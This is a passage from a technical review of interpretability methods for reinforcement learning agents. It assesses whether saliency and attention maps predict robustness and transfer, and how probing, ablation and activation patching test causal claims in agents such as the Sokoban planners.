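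These findings depend on the saliency method. When Lapuschkin and colleagues computed gradient maps for the standard networks, the tunnel received no saliency. They prefer the LRP maps because those maps are clearer and match the change in play. However, they used the α = 1, β = 0 rule, and Sixt and colleagues found that maps made with this rule depend too little on the output. Without a test that changes the tunnel, the relevance assigned to it is weak evidence that the networks use it to choose moves.

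### Attention over time in Decision Transformers

A Decision Transformer learns from recorded trajectories instead of playing during training. It receives a sequence of desired returns, observations and actions, and learns to predict the next action:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

R is the return-to-go, the total reward from a given step to the end of the recording. To use the trained network, a researcher sets a high return-to-go and lets the network generate actions that fit it.

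In *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, Moodley, Thambi and colleagues (2024) trained decision transformers on two tasks from the first-person game Doom, where an agent can combine actions such as moving and shooting. Their design gives each part of a combined action its own token. A convolutional network compresses each picture into one token before the attention layers, so the attention weights connect moments in the game, not regions of the screen. A large weight on an earlier picture therefore does not show which object in it mattered.

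In Deadly Corridor, where the agent must get past armed enemies, several heads put high weight on moments when the agent detected an enemy or fired at one. In at least two heads, the attack tokens at steps 31 and 32 put high weight on the image from step 21, when the agent was firing. In My Way Home, a maze task, some heads connected the actions for turning a corner to an earlier turning action.

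Moodley and colleagues interpret these patterns as the influence of key moments on later actions. Their evidence is mostly heatmaps of individual episodes. The network has 64 attention heads, so some are likely to show a pattern that makes sense to a viewer even if it has little effect on play. The researchers did not remove any heads to test for such an effect. A simple test of the firing example would be to replace the picture from step 21 with one that has no enemy and see whether the agent still attacks at steps 31 and 32.

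Splitting actions into more tokens also makes the attention weights hard to compare with those of an ordinary Decision Transformer. In Deadly Corridor, the ordinary version has three tokens per step and the new one has six. If every token had equal weight, pictures would receive a third of the total in the ordinary version and a sixth in the new one, only because the input is divided differently.

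### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Few studies have examined whether vision transformers and convolutional networks learn to attend to different things when trained with the same algorithm. Several researchers have compared the two designs, but mainly on how well the agents play. Pandey's saliency study included a transformer agent but did not isolate the effect of its network.

Tao, Reda and van de Panne (2022) made the most carefully controlled comparison of scores, in *Evaluating Vision Transformer Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*. They trained both designs with soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses a replay buffer, and kept the networks similar in size. They also gave some transformers an extra training task, such as filling in hidden patches of the picture. The table shows average rewards over five runs after 500,000 updates.

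| Task | Plain transformer | Transformer with hidden patches | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin a finger joint | 759 | 952 | 844 |
| Swing up a pole | 862 | 868 | 872 |
| Reach a target | 230 | 362 | 910 |
| Run | 480 | 552 | 837 |
| Walk | 842 | 844 | 970 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 486 | 974 | 925 |

The convolutional network beat the plain transformer on all six tasks. The additional task of filling in hidden patches helped the transformer, but it would complicate a comparison of attention because it rewards a network for representing the background as well as the objects that matter for control.

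Other comparisons have different complications. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Swin Transformers* (2022) reports much better Atari scores when a transformer replaces DQN's convolutional layers. But the researchers chose the transformer's settings by searching over many combinations, and training took three to four times as long. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) uses SAC for both designs but gives the transformers 96-pixel images and the convolutional networks 84-pixel ones. Trumpp and colleagues' results suggest that this difference in resolution could affect attention as well as scores.

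*Pretraining the Vision Transformer using self-supervised methods* (2022) has a more useful design for studying attention. It compares transformers with the standard Atari network and a deeper convolutional network of similar size, all trained with Rainbow on the same ten games. Researchers could apply the same saliency method to agents like these before and after training. Tao and colleagues' pole task would also be a good place to start. The plain transformer and the convolutional network scored within about 10 points of each other on that task, so a difference in attention would be unlikely to come from a difference in skill.

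## Whether attention predicts robustness and transfer

Robustness is how well an agent's performance holds when the observation changes but the task stays the same, for example when a racing game shows its grass in a different shade. Transfer is how well a trained agent performs in levels, scenes or tasks it was not trained on, such as a new racetrack. An agent can have one without the other. It might drive well on any track as long as the grass is green, or drive one memorised track in any colours.

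The argument that attention predicts robustness and transfer assumes that an agent will do worse when a feature it relies on changes, and that attention shows which features it relies on. An agent that attends to things irrelevant to the task should therefore fail when those things change.

A policy with one output and two inputs shows when this works:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a linear policy steers a car using the position of the road and the brightness of the grass, with weight w on brightness. If the brightness changes by Δx, the steering angle changes by wΔx. The weight w is the gradient saliency of the grass, so if Δx is known, saliency exactly predicts the change in steering. It does not predict the change in score, because a small steering error may not matter on a wide road. In a deep network, gradients are also unreliable for predicting the effects of large changes, such as a new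 background.

Agents sometimes rely on features that have nothing to do with the task, which Song and colleagues (2020) called observational overfitting. Beylier and colleagues describe these features as spurious but correlated with reward. In a platform game, for example, the clouds might scroll as the player advances, so their position indicates progress. An agent that uses the clouds could score well in training and then fail when the sky looks different, even though the rules and the best moves are the same.

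### An agent that selects ten patches

Attention should predict robustness best in an agent that can use only the areas it attends to. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) came close to building such an agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*. Their agent cuts a 96 by 96 pixel colour image into 529 overlapping patches, each 7 pixels wide. For each patch, a self-attention layer computes a key and a query, each made of four numbers. The layer then distributes a total weight of 1 from each patch across all the patches, and the agent keeps the ten patches that receive the most weight.

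A small recurrent network, the controller, chooses the action. It receives only the positions of the ten patches (20 numbers), not their colours or anything from the other 519 patches.

Picking a top ten is a discrete choice that gradients cannot train, so Tang and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which tries many versions of the weights and moves towards those that score well. Their agent has 3,667 weights in total, compared with about 446,000 in their PPO baseline.

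They trained the design on two games: CarRacing, where the agent earns points for covering a randomly generated track, and DoomTakeCover, where it dodges fireballs and earns a point for every step it survives. They then changed how the games looked without retraining the agents. In CarRacing, they shifted the colours of the road and grass, put black bars down both sides of the screen, or added a red blob near the car. The table shows average scores over 100 games.

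| CarRacing agent | Original | New colours | Black bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch selection | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

A world model is a network that learns to predict how a scene will develop. The one in the table first learned to compress and reconstruct whole pictures, so the part that chose actions received information about everything on the screen, relevant or not. The genetic algorithm agent had the same network design but learned all its weights from the game score.

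In DoomTakeCover, the patch-selecting agent scored 1,125 in the original game, 934 with higher walls, 1,120 with a new floor and 1,035 with a block of text on the screen. The world-model agent scored 959 in the original game and between 218 and 243 in the modified versions.

The red blob barely affected the performance of the PPO and genetic algorithm agents, so Tang and colleagues' conclusion that their agent generalises well while the others fail is too strong for that test. The patch-selecting agent was still the most robust overall, but selecting patches may not be the only reason, because it also differed from the PPO agent in size, memory and training method. Its controller also receives no colours, so a new shade of grass can affect it only by changing which patches are selected. Repeating the test with a controller that also receives the ten patches' colours would help to separate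 the effect of selecting patches from the effect of using only their positions.

### Changes that defeated the agent

Tang and colleagues also found changes that their agent could not handle. When they drew a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake lane. When they replaced the grass with online videos, it stopped at a cat with a white belly. With random noise as the background, its average score was −58.

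These failures are possible because every patch votes, including those the agent discards. A new background can receive enough votes to push the road out of the top ten. Maps from ordinary games could not have shown this, since the cat and the noise never appeared there, and an agent that ignores grass will not necessarily ignore whatever replaces it.

Tang and colleagues then trained new agents in the noisy game. These agents selected only patches of noise, never the road, yet they scored 452 with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. Someone who saw only their attention maps would expect them to be unable to drive. The agents could probably locate the road from the positions of the noisy patches, because the road itself had no noise.

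Similarly, the DoomTakeCover agent often selected the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the picture of the player's face, which gives no information about the fireballs. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller used the panel as a fixed point for judging distances. None of their three changes altered the panel, so they did not test this explanation.

The CarRacing maps suggest that the agent could fail even without new objects in the scene. The agent mostly selected the left edge of the road, and Tang and colleagues point out that the car always drives counter-clockwise. The agent might therefore do badly on a clockwise track, which a researcher could test by mirroring the game.

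Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests suited attention-based methods, because the tests left the important objects unchanged. If they had changed how the road's edges looked, their agent might have done as badly as the others, or worse.

### Relevant objects can still mislead

Sorting objects into relevant and irrelevant ones is not enough to predict failure. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, yet their saliency maps looked sensible.

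A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let b be the height of the ball and o the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose the agent moves its own paddle to the height

p = ab + (1 − a)o

During training, o stays close to b, so agents with any value of a between 0 and 1 play almost equally well. If the opponent instead stands still at height 0 and the ball arrives at height 20, an agent with a = 0.9 moves to 18 and may well reach the ball, while one with a = 0.2 moves to 4 and misses.

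In this example, the ball's saliency is a and the opponent's is 1 − a, so an accurate saliency map would distinguish the two agents. But a researcher who only checked whether saliency fell on game objects or on the background would give both agents a perfect score. To predict the failure, the researcher would need to know that the ball and the opponent move together in training but might not later.

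High attention to an object can predict success under one change and failure under another, even if every good player needs that object. For example, an agent that tracks only the ball is robust to a frozen opponent but may fail if the ball changes colour.

### Fixed and moving buttons

Beylier and colleagues looked for overfitting in PPO agents that controlled a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In their choice reaction task, a display shows a colour and the agent has four seconds to press the matching button out of four. The agents attended more to proprioception, the sense of the body's own position and movement, than to vision. Because the buttons never moved, an agent could look at the display and then repeat a memorised movement without looking for the button.

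Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random. After 50 million steps, the agents trained with moving buttons paid significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009), a large difference of 1.31 standard deviations. They describe the test as a paired t-test, which would require each agent in one group to be matched with an agent in the other. However, the reported effect size and p-value match an unpaired test, which is the right choice for separately trained agents. When they repeated the analysis with gradient saliency, the difference was in the same direction but inconclusive.

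The experiment shows that training conditions can change attention, but not that attention predicts transfer, because Beylier and colleagues report no test of the fixed-button agents on moving buttons. Those agents might well fail, as the overfitting explanation implies, but they might use vision to correct their movements when a button is out of place.

The agents that attended more to the buttons also did much worse at their own task, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the fixed-button agents. Beylier and colleagues attribute this to the moving version being harder. The two groups therefore differ in skill as well as in attention.

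Testing all 20 agents on both versions would be more informative. If attention predicts transfer, even among the fixed-button agents, those that attend more to the buttons should cope better when the buttons move. Beylier and colleagues list predicting robustness and generalisation as a possible future use of their method.

### Varied training in CoinRun

Moving the buttons made training more varied, which may affect both what a network learns and how easily people can interpret it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied this in CoinRun using attribution, a form of saliency that divides an output among the features in a hidden layer. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that networks tend to develop interpretable features if, and only if, the training examples are diverse enough. In their experiments, agents trained on more levels had more features that the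 researchers could interpret and did better on new levels.

The number of training levels could be a confounder here, producing both the readable features and the better transfer. A readable saliency map might then be a sign of good transfer only when the agents being compared trained on different numbers of levels. A researcher who knows those numbers could make the same prediction without computing a map. Trumpp and colleagues' image resolution study leaves a similar question open.

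### Using saliency to train agents

If attention to irrelevant pixels makes agents fragile, training agents to ignore those pixels should make them more robust. Bertoin and colleagues tried this in 2022 with saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN). *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains that SGQN guides attention towards task-relevant areas in ordinary images and tries to keep it there when the images change. The paper's own method, SCPL, also guides attention in the changed images.

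SCPL builds on soft actor-critic, the algorithm Tao and colleagues used to compare transformers with convolutional networks. For each training picture s, the software also makes an altered copy. It computes the gradient of the action value Q(s, a) with respect to the pixels, keeps the pixels with the highest gradients and blacks out the rest. The result is a masked picture ŝ. Training then reduces the penalty

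(Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a))²

If the network predicts a value of 5 for the full picture and 3 for the masked one, the penalty is 4. The network can reduce it by making its prediction depend less on the blacked-out pixels. SCPL applies the same penalty to the altered copy.

This formula does not identify the pixels that matter for the task. If a network relied on the background, the mask would keep the background. The network must learn to ignore it through other parts of the training, such as the requirement to predict the same value for a picture and its altered copy. Sun and colleagues also compute the gradients with guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depended on the network's weights in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The masks may therefore partly reflect edges in the picture instead of what the network uses.

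One further component of SCPL trains the network to predict the next situation and the reward, and another keeps the policy's action probabilities similar for a picture and its altered copy.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, such as walking and catching a ball in a cup. The hardest test used distracting video backgrounds. They also measured how well the salient pixels matched the task-relevant regions, using AUC and the F1 score, both of which are 1 for a perfect match. SVEA, an earlier method, trains on ordinary and altered images without using saliency.

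| Method | Average return with video backgrounds | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 467 | 0.833 | 0.462 |
| SGQN | 747 | 0.862 | 0.463 |
| SCPL | 853 | 0.908 | 0.566 |

Plain soft actor-critic averaged only 145. SCPL had the highest return on all five tasks with these backgrounds. Sun and colleagues say that SCPL beat the other methods in 13 of the 15 combinations of task and visual change, but their figures show nine wins and one tie.

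AUC ranks the three methods in the same order as their returns, as expected if attention predicts performance. With only three methods, though, this would happen by chance one time in six. F1 is a poor guide to returns, since SVEA and SGQN have almost identical F1 scores but their returns differ by 280 points.

Sun and colleagues also added the components to soft actor-critic step by step. With video backgrounds, the component that includes the saliency penalty raised the average return from 145 to 733. This component also trains the value function on altered pictures, so the gain doesn't come from saliency alone. SVEA, which also trains on altered pictures, reached 467, so the saliency penalty accounts for roughly the rest of the gain, though the two methods may differ in other settings. The component that predicts the next situation and the reward, which has no saliency penalty, raised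 the return to 403 when used alone.

The benefit of saliency guidance also varied between tasks. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, SGQN did better than SVEA in the training scene, averaging 77.4 against 65.7. It did worse with new colours and table textures, averaging 36.7 against 48.5 in the easier test and 42.0 against 46.7 in the harder one. SCPL had the highest average in every setting.

In a driving simulator, the agents trained at noon in clear weather, then drove in rain and at sunset. SCPL agents drove an average distance of 352 before a collision or the time limit, compared with 208 for SGQN, but both had driven more than 600 in the training conditions. This test mixes robustness with transfer because some of the weather changed the road's appearance and also made it slippery, so an agent could skid even if it attended to the right parts of the road.

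Sun and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for keeping the actions consistent. They derive an upper limit on the loss of expected return when the pictures change:

loss ≤ [2εγ / (1 − γ)²] × D

D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities for the original and changed pictures, ε is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is the discount factor. If D is zero, the agent acts as before and loses nothing, whatever it attends to. As D grows, the limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful. At γ = 0.99, a divergence of 0.001 would allow a loss of almost 20ε.

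### Attention and success in robot policies

The most direct evidence that attention predicts robustness comes from policies that learned by imitating an expert's actions. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, trained simulated robot arms on ten tasks, with 25 expert demonstrations for each. The policies received no rewards and trained on fixed recordings, so unlike agents that learn from reward, they did not choose which situations they experienced during training.

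Tsagkas and colleagues gave each policy visual input from one of 14 frozen networks, which other researchers had trained on large collections of images or video. Their method, AFA, adds an attention layer on top of the frozen network, with a single query that the policy learns during training.

They tested the policies in familiar scenes and then in scenes with new lighting or table textures. AFA had little effect in familiar scenes, where average success rose from 63.1 to 66.4 per cent. In the altered scenes, it improved success for most of the vision networks and tripled it for some. It did not help with CLIP or a standard vision transformer, two networks whose original training emphasised the whole picture.

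Adding attention was not enough by itself. TokenLearner, another layer that learns to weight parts of the picture, did poorly in both familiar and altered scenes. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that this is because TokenLearner averages over the picture in a way that loses the locations of objects, and because it computes its weights entirely from the current picture, so an unfamiliar scene can distort them. AFA instead matches the picture against a fixed query.

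The method also worked on two physical robots:

| Task | Scene | Success without AFA | Success with AFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a box in a can | Familiar | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Put a box in a can | With distracting objects | 17.5% | 75.0% |
| Push an object | Familiar | 80% | 80% |
| Push an object | With distractors or new lighting | 0% | 100% |

Each figure for the first task comes from 20 trials, with up to seven everyday objects as distractors. The pushing experiment was much smaller, and its AFA policy did better in altered scenes than in familiar ones, probably by chance.

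Tsagkas and colleagues then looked for features of the attention maps that correlated with success in the altered simulated scenes. They computed the maps on images from the expert demonstrations, for the policies that used vision transformers. This setup tests prediction, because the attention comes from familiar scenes and the success rate from altered ones. The share of attention weight on the robot arm and the task's objects had a correlation of 0.81 with success.

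The other measure was entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated:

H = −Σ αᵢ ln αᵢ

The entropy H of attention over 100 patches ranges from 0, when all the weight is on one patch, to about 4.6, when every patch has the same weight. Entropy had a correlation of −0.87 with success, so policies with more concentrated attention tended to do better.

Both correlations are high, but they combine policies with and without AFA. AFA raised success and also made attention more focused, which could create a strong overall correlation even if attention predicted nothing within either group. These invented figures show how:

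| Policies | Attention on the task | Success in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Without AFA | 20%, 25%, 30% | 12%, 10%, 12% |
| With AFA | 50%, 55%, 60% | 35%, 33%, 35% |

The correlation is 0.96 across all six policies but zero within each group of three. In this example, knowing whether a policy has AFA would be enough to predict its success, and the attention map would not improve the prediction.

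The maps also differ in meaning between the groups. With AFA, the weights come from a layer trained on the task, whereas without AFA they come from a frozen vision network that was not trained on the task. The policy may ignore much of what that network attends to.

Entropy has another weakness as a predictor: it measures only how concentrated attention is, not where it is directed. Tang and colleagues' agent always keeps ten patches, but all ten can be in the wrong place.

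Tsagkas and colleagues call their two measures predictors of performance, but they found both patterns in policies they had already tested and do not report using them to predict how a new policy would perform.

### World models under attack

Deliberate attacks are a harder test of robustness, because the attacker chooses the change that does the most harm. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents of the Dreamer family on 20 simulated control tasks. Dreamer agents have a world model and learn their policy partly from imagined sequences of events. The four versions differ mainly in how they learn to represent images. Before the attacks, all four succeeded on at least 97 per cent of the robot-arm tasks.

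The attacker knows the network's weights and can change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on the predicted value or on the agent's internal memory could do as much damage as attacks on its action probabilities. Changes early in an episode were especially harmful. A saliency map that explains only the current action could miss this damage, because a corrupted memory can affect actions long after the attack stops.

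Their tests include a measure called the Target Ratio, which is the share of the policy's occlusion saliency that falls inside the target region.

A share like this can miss what makes an agent vulnerable. For a small attack, the greatest possible change in an output y is approximately

ε Σ |∂y/∂xᵢ|

The sum covers every pixel, so the result depends on the total size of the slopes, not on where they are. Suppose two agents each have 80 per cent of their saliency on the target, but the slopes add up to 10 for one and 100 for the other. With ε = 0.01, an attacker can change the first agent's output by about 0.1 and the second's by about 1. Scaling both maps to add up to one removes this difference from the maps.

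Four agents are also too few to establish a pattern. If Target Ratio were unrelated to robustness, the two measures would still rank four agents in the same order one time in 24.

### What would make attention a forecast

To test whether a pattern found in one set of agents is predictive, researchers would have to use it to predict the behaviour of other agents. They would use the first set to choose the attention measure, the type of change to the environment, and a rule for predicting the loss of score from attention. They would then compute attention for new agents and record the predictions before testing those agents in the changed environment.

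They could judge the predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σ(d − m)²

Here d is a new agent's actual loss, d̂ is the loss predicted from its attention, and m is the average loss in the first set of agents. Suppose two new agents lose 10 and 50 points, m is 30, and the attention rule predicted 20 and 40. The squared errors add up to 200 for the rule and 800 for the average, so R² is 0.75. An R² of zero or below means the rule predicts no better than guessing m for every agent.

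In Guo and colleagues' study, agents that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical attention maps. A rule that predicts robustness or transfer from attention could therefore succeed on new agents only because they use the same algorithms as the old ones. A harder test would leave out a whole algorithm or vision network. For instance, Tsagkas and colleagues could find the relationship with six of their vision transformers and predict the results for the seventh.

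Existing results suggest where such rules might fail. One rule for Breakout is that agents with high attention to the bricks fail when the bricks change colour. This rule fits all four algorithms at their standard settings, but it works less well for QR-DQN agents with small replay buffers.

To be useful, attention should also improve on forecasts from simpler information that a researcher may already have, such as the agent's training score, its algorithm and how varied its training was. Another simple test, which takes little compute, is to run the network on a few altered images and measure how much its action probabilities change. In a simulator, it is often easiest to run the changed game itself, so forecasts from attention would be most valuable for physical robots, where failed trials can be slow or dangerous. Even if a forecast succeeds, experiments on the network itself are needed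 to determine whether attention causes the robustness.

Finally, the predictions need to cover changes that introduce new objects as well as changes to familiar ones. Attention maps from ordinary CarRacing games can show how much an agent attends to grass, but finding out whether it would stop for a cat requires testing it on frames with a cat added.

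## Testing causal claims by changing the network itself

Comparison studies suggest that a training choice changes what an agent attends to, which in turn makes the agent fragile. In Breakout, larger replay buffers raised agents' attention to the bricks, and agents with high attention to the bricks failed when the bricks changed colour. To test whether larger buffers make agents fragile by raising this attention, researchers have to intervene on the network itself.

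### The chain from training to fragility

The Breakout experiments by Beylier and colleagues each changed one thing and held others fixed:

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed fixed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four algorithms | Learning rule, outputs, data and settings | Game and network design | The algorithm as a whole affects attention |
| Recoloured bricks | Colour of the bricks | Each trained agent | DQN and QR-DQN agents depend on the bricks' appearance |
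| Replay buffer | Buffer size | Learning rule, outputs and other settings | Buffer size affects attention and, in DQN agents, fragility |

None of these experiments changed an agent's attention while holding its training fixed. Attention is also a measurement that researchers compute after training, so it can't make an agent fragile. Fragility may come from reliance, meaning how strongly information about the bricks affects the network's choice of move. Attention is an estimate of reliance, but other changes in the network can also raise measured attention.

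Suppose a network computes a brick signal b and adds wb to the score for moving left. If recolouring the bricks changes the signal by Δb, the score changes by wΔb. These are two invented agents:

| Agent | Weight w | Change in signal Δb | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy reliance | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Narrow tuning | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The narrowly tuned agent gives the bricks little weight, but its brick signal reacts sharply to the exact shade of grey. The gradient saliency of the bricks is w multiplied by the slope of b, so both agents can have the same saliency as well as the same fragility. A large buffer might produce either kind of agent. If it produces narrow tuning, the tuning causes both the high saliency and the fragility, and reliance on the bricks does not explain the buffer's effect.

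Setting w to 1 in both trained agents would tell them apart, because the change in score would fall from 3 to 1 in the agent with heavy reliance and stay at 3 in the other. For a real DQN agent, a researcher could find the units that respond to bricks, scale down their outgoing weights and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Those units may also carry information about the ball, so the test would be valid only if the agent kept its score in the ordinary game. As a control, the researcher could scale down the outgoing weights of an equal number of randomly chosen units.

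Training with a saliency penalty, as in saliency-guided training, comes close to this experiment. A researcher could train two agents with the same large buffer and penalise only one for saliency on the bricks. However, the penalty affects every update, so it could also change the tuning, the agent's skill and the situations it reaches. A network can also reduce its gradient saliency on the bricks without relying on them less, by making its response flat near their usual shade. Penalising a third agent for saliency on the score display would show how much of the effect comes from having any penalty.

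### Probing, ablation and activation patching

To change how a network uses an object, researchers first have to find where the network represents it. They often start with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a layer's activity contains some piece of information. The researcher records the activity g on many observations, labels each observation, and fits a list of weights wₖ for each class k. The score for a class is

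lₖ = wₖ · g

and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. If the activity is (2, 1), and the weights are (1, 0) for "ball on the left" and (0, 1) for "ball on the right", the scores are 2 and 1, so the probe predicts left. The researcher then tests the probe on new observations and compares it with a probe fitted to the raw input, in case the probe is working out the answer itself. Even a perfect probe does not show that the network uses the information.

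Ablation tests whether the network depends on a component. The researcher sets the component's activity to zero, or to its average over many observations, and measures how the output changes. A large change can mean that the component matters, or that the replacement value disrupted the network because it is unlike the component's normal activity.

Activation patching replaces the activity with a value from another run of the network:

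1. Run the network on an original observation and save its activity.
2. Run it on an altered observation.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one component's activity with the saved value.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual and measure the output.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, express the result as a restoration score:

restoration = (y_patched − y_altered) / (y_original − y_altered)

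Suppose a Breakout agent scores moving left 3 points higher than moving right on the original screen, but 1 point lower after the bricks change colour. If patching one group of units raises the difference to 2, the restoration is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

Breakout suits activation patching because two screens can be identical except for the colour of the bricks. A researcher could let a DQN agent play the recoloured game while patching in activity from the same screens in their original colours. If patching only the brick-related units restored normal play, the recolouring must have disrupted play through those units.

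### Finding and changing plans in a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probing and interventions to study how an agent plans its moves in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game's rules. The researchers avoided saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective.

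The agent has a recurrent network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each layer's memory is an 8 by 8 grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan using two facts about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could label the squares only after a game ended, because the labels depend on what the agent did later.

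The main probes used only the 32 numbers for one square, so each had just 160 weights. They were trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others. They predicted both facts far better than probes fitted to the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares' memory helped little, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square.

The probes' predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some examples, the agent started with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. These are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured the plans' accuracy over 1,000 games. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each game, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the probes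 predicted its later moves more accurately, as one would expect if the agent was refining a plan.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers changed the memory directly. They added a probe's weights for a class to the activity g at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

Adding the weights for a class to a square's activity pushes that activity towards the class. The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

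| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The interventions changed the agent's route in the predicted direction while the network's weights stayed the same, which is strong evidence that the agent's moves depend on these representations. In the examples shown, the decoded plan also changed. A saliency map alone cannot support the claim that a representation produces a behaviour.

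The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate at redirecting the agent had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across the five sets. Any strong disturbance along the short route may steer the agent away from it, and these levels have only one other route. The gap between the two columns is therefore a better measure of the plan's own effect than the 98.8 per cent. The 200 levels of each type are also rotated and mirrored versions of 25 designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

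Bush and colleagues also found that the probes became accurate at about the same point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. This fits their explanation but is weaker evidence, since many abilities improve together during training.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

A probe can find a plan without revealing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) investigated how another DRC network makes its plans. This network also has three layers and runs them three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels" that store future moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

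To check these labels, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps while letting them respond to the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels caused a 57.6 per cent drop in the solve rate, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3 per cent drop, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

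They then edited channels in 10,000 game situations and counted how often the agent took a different move that they had chosen:

| What the researchers used to change the move | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, single squares | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

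The next-action channels feed the final choice of move, so their high scores are weak evidence of planning. The box-movement channels provide better evidence because they hold moves that may be many steps away. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the agent-movement channels' lower score to cases where the agent was pushing a box, when those channels do not control the move.

They conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also weights channels that merely vary with the plan. This is too strong for the box-movement probe, since interventions using it changed the move 82.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as interventions on the channels did. It describes the agent-movement probe more accurately.

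The network's weights show how it builds a plan. Some filters place the first moves of a route next to boxes and targets. Others, called plan extension kernels, extend the route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along a blocked route until it disappears. When two routes for a box conflict, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

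Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this explanation by editing the trained weights. After they removed the connections between "box down" and "box right", two competing routes stayed active together. They also tried the network, which had trained on 10 by 10 boards, on a 40 by 40 board. The original network failed because its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the plan extension weights by 1.4, the network could form longer routes and solved the level.

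These edits change one mechanism in a trained network without retraining it, which is close to the experiment missing for Breakout. They were possible because the researchers had already worked out what the weights do. The researchers still cannot explain 21 of the channels, how the agent switches between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen plan.

### Attention heads that matter and heads that don't

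Researchers can test whether an attention head's weights matter by ablating that head. Gupta and colleagues did this in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. The network has 18 layers, each with three heads for comparing columns. TabPFN-2.5 is not a reinforcement learning agent, but the test also applies to agents with attention layers.

In one task, the network had to predict y = ab + c from examples. Gupta and colleagues measured how concentrated each head's attention was, using entropy scaled so that 1 means evenly spread. Heads 0 and 2 in the first layer were equally concentrated, both scoring 0.22. Ablating Head 2 changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, while ablating Head 0 had almost no effect. A head can therefore concentrate its attention on a few inputs even though ablating it barely changes the prediction.

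The effect of Head 2 was also small in absolute terms, and the study covers only two artificial tasks. In the other task, Head 2 had its largest effect in a much later layer, which Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute to the task's complexity. But heads in different layers have separate weights even when they share a number, so the result may just mean that different heads matter in different tasks.

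In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a closer link between attention and influence in Qwen3 language models. These models can write out their reasoning before answering or answer directly, in which case the prompt contains an empty block where the reasoning would go. When the researchers trained the models to solve maths problems in direct mode, the models' internal activity moved towards that of the reasoning mode.

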